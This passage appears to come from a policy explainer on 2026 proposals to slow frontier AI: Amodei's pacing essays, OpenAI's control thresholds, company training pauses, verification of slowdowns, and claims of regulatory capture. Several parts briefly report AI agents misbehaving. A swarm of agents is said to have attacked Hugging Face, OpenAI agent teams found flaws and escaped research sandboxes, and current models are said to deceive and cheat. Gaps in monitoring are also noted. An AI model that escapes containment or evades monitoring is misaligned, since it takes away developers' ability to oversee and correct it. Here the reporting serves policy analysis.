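Reports also have to come often enough. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. That limit is about half the time OpenAI took to notify Australia after recording the Medicare breach. Six months would be too long in a fast takeoff. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example of an intelligence explosion, software becomes about 50 times better in the last six months.

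### Amodei's plan to slow down

By September 2026, Amodei had decided that companies needed to slow down as well as invest in safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of agents could behave.

He worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His warning depends on agents becoming much more capable while remaining about as badly aligned as those in July. It would not come true if progress slowed or if companies fixed the behaviour first, and he is proposing that they do both.

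His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of cooperation are legally difficult and would need government support.
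3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability, and to use that time for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He does not want companies to stop training models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those behaviors directly.

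On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into proposals for American law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

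### How rivals and governments answered

In response to the September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Elon Musk also supported the idea.

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company says that even a perfectly aligned system could end up outside human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold of ability, starting with whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. UA.News points out that,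 unlike Amodei, OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. For example, one model might divide a passage into 100 tokens and have a perplexity of 8, while another divides it into 150 tokens and has a perplexity of 4. Both predict the whole passage equally well, because 8^100 equals 4^150, even though the second model's score looks much better. Regulators could fix this by setting a standard test. Even then, perplexity might be a poor guide to the abilities a model gains later through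 reinforcement learning.

The American government has mostly preferred voluntary measures. President Donald Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down, and his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

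The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments have a dialogue on AI. These would help in an emergency, but neither is an agreement to slow AI development.

### The pauses of 2026

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them do so. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause gave the company time to repair specific flaws, which is far easier than making agents that don't try to escape. METR and Redwood had not verified that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses they found in its monitoring.

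Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved to safety-related work and over 100 more employees were moving. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period, with exceptions for safety work.

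These commitments are easier to reverse than a law. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception applies when competition is closest and the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

The measures also gain much less time than the year or two Amodei wants, according to estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. The table gives the median estimates.

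| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates assume that companies apply the waiting period throughout the takeoff and, in the 60-to-90-day case, to every small improvement in an AI model from January 2027. For Anthropic's six-week training delay, the takeoff model gives a slowdown of only two or three days because research continues during the pause, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Even the highest estimate is less than half a year, and all of them are very uncertain because they depend on how the takeoff model represents something that hasn't happened.

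### Fear that rivals will continue

Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must stay ahead of China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

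The United States can slow AI development only so much on its own without losing its lead. If American companies lost two years and Chinese companies lost none, a 12-month American lead would become a 12-month deficit. Amodei proposes slowing China down too, chiefly through export controls on chips, though these would be less effective against copied methods or stolen models.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, which the United States can't gain without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. His plan is harder to start than Amodei's but would gain much more time if China agreed.

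Whether rivals can agree depends on how much each would gain by cheating. Suppose two companies each value both slowing down at 4, both racing at 2, and slowing alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 3, because it endangers everyone, a company does better by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Reliable inspections could provide that confidence. If racing alone is worth 5, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so an agreement would also need penalties.

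OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

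### Checking that others have slowed down

Arms-control inspectors would find it harder to measure how fast AI is improving itself than to count missiles, which are large and stay the same from day to day. Satellites can photograph a datacenter but can't show what its chips are doing, and a datacenter training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

Total computing isn't conclusive evidence either, because a company could greatly increase its automated research by reassigning chips it already had. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Only 27 percent went to serving paid use, and the rest went to training, research, free users and other purposes.

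Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, could see that change from the inside. They would still need records that AI agents couldn't alter, the skill to understand the research, and freedom to report what they found. The 14-day rule shows how difficult the judgments could be. It allows safety work and forbids work on making future models more capable, but a tool that finds errors in training code may serve both purposes.

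Lifland prefers a cap on the computing used for AI research, which might be easier to check than a limit on ability. Amodei would rather block models that pass an ability threshold without adequate safeguards. A cap becomes less effective as software improves. At the recent rate of about threefold a year, better software would make up for a halving of compute in less than eight months, although the cap should also slow software research. An ability threshold doesn't have this weakness, but regulators can enforce it only if their tests measure ability correctly.

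Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict both large training runs and dangerous research. They make verification central because the parties don't trust each other. Large training runs should be easier to detect than dangerous research, since they need many chips for months. Research that makes existing chips more productive could continue in smaller experiments, so an agreement might be better at limiting the size of models than at controlling a software-driven intelligence explosion.

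Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare by increasing oversight of the datacenters that do automated research and by developing ways to pause particular workloads. They also warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except the one it favours. The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before anyone has agreed to limits.

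### Do the companies warn out of self-interest?

Warnings that AI is dangerously powerful also advertise it, and companies that help write the rules may favor themselves. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to achieve "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

Some evidence supports the charge. In October, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and an Anthropic lobbyist then promised changes, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei published his November essay 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Világgazdaság argues that slower development could even raise profits, because so much of Anthropic's computing brings in no revenue. The techtrenches.dev post notes that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when training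 would have started, and that the company's products kept appearing on schedule.

Other evidence weighs against this charge. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a training delay of more than a month, listing it as a business risk in a filing where a false statement carries legal risk. The share price rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. Amodei now says that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that following it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, also doubts the charge, because regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry.

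A warning can be true even if the company issuing it profits from it. The company's motive matters most for claims that only the companies can check. When Amodei wrote in September that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, readers had good reason to discount it. METR's November report independently supported an acceleration over the past year, but not his claim that the danger would arrive next year. Motive has no bearing on whether research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, or on how long a government takes to pass a law.

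Many people with less to gain share the concern. The university researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, although three of their co-authors work for OpenAI or Anthropic. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies it studies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. He wants them to agree not to enter dangerous territory without outside auditing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

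Some of the strongest criticism of Anthropic comes from people who think it is doing too little. Zvi Mowshowitz supports many of the proposed laws, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he calls Anthropic's idea of the best safety practice "woefully inadequate". He and Lifland don't sell AI models, though both built their reputations partly by warning about them.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell AI models, disagree with much of the case for emergency measures. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict development.
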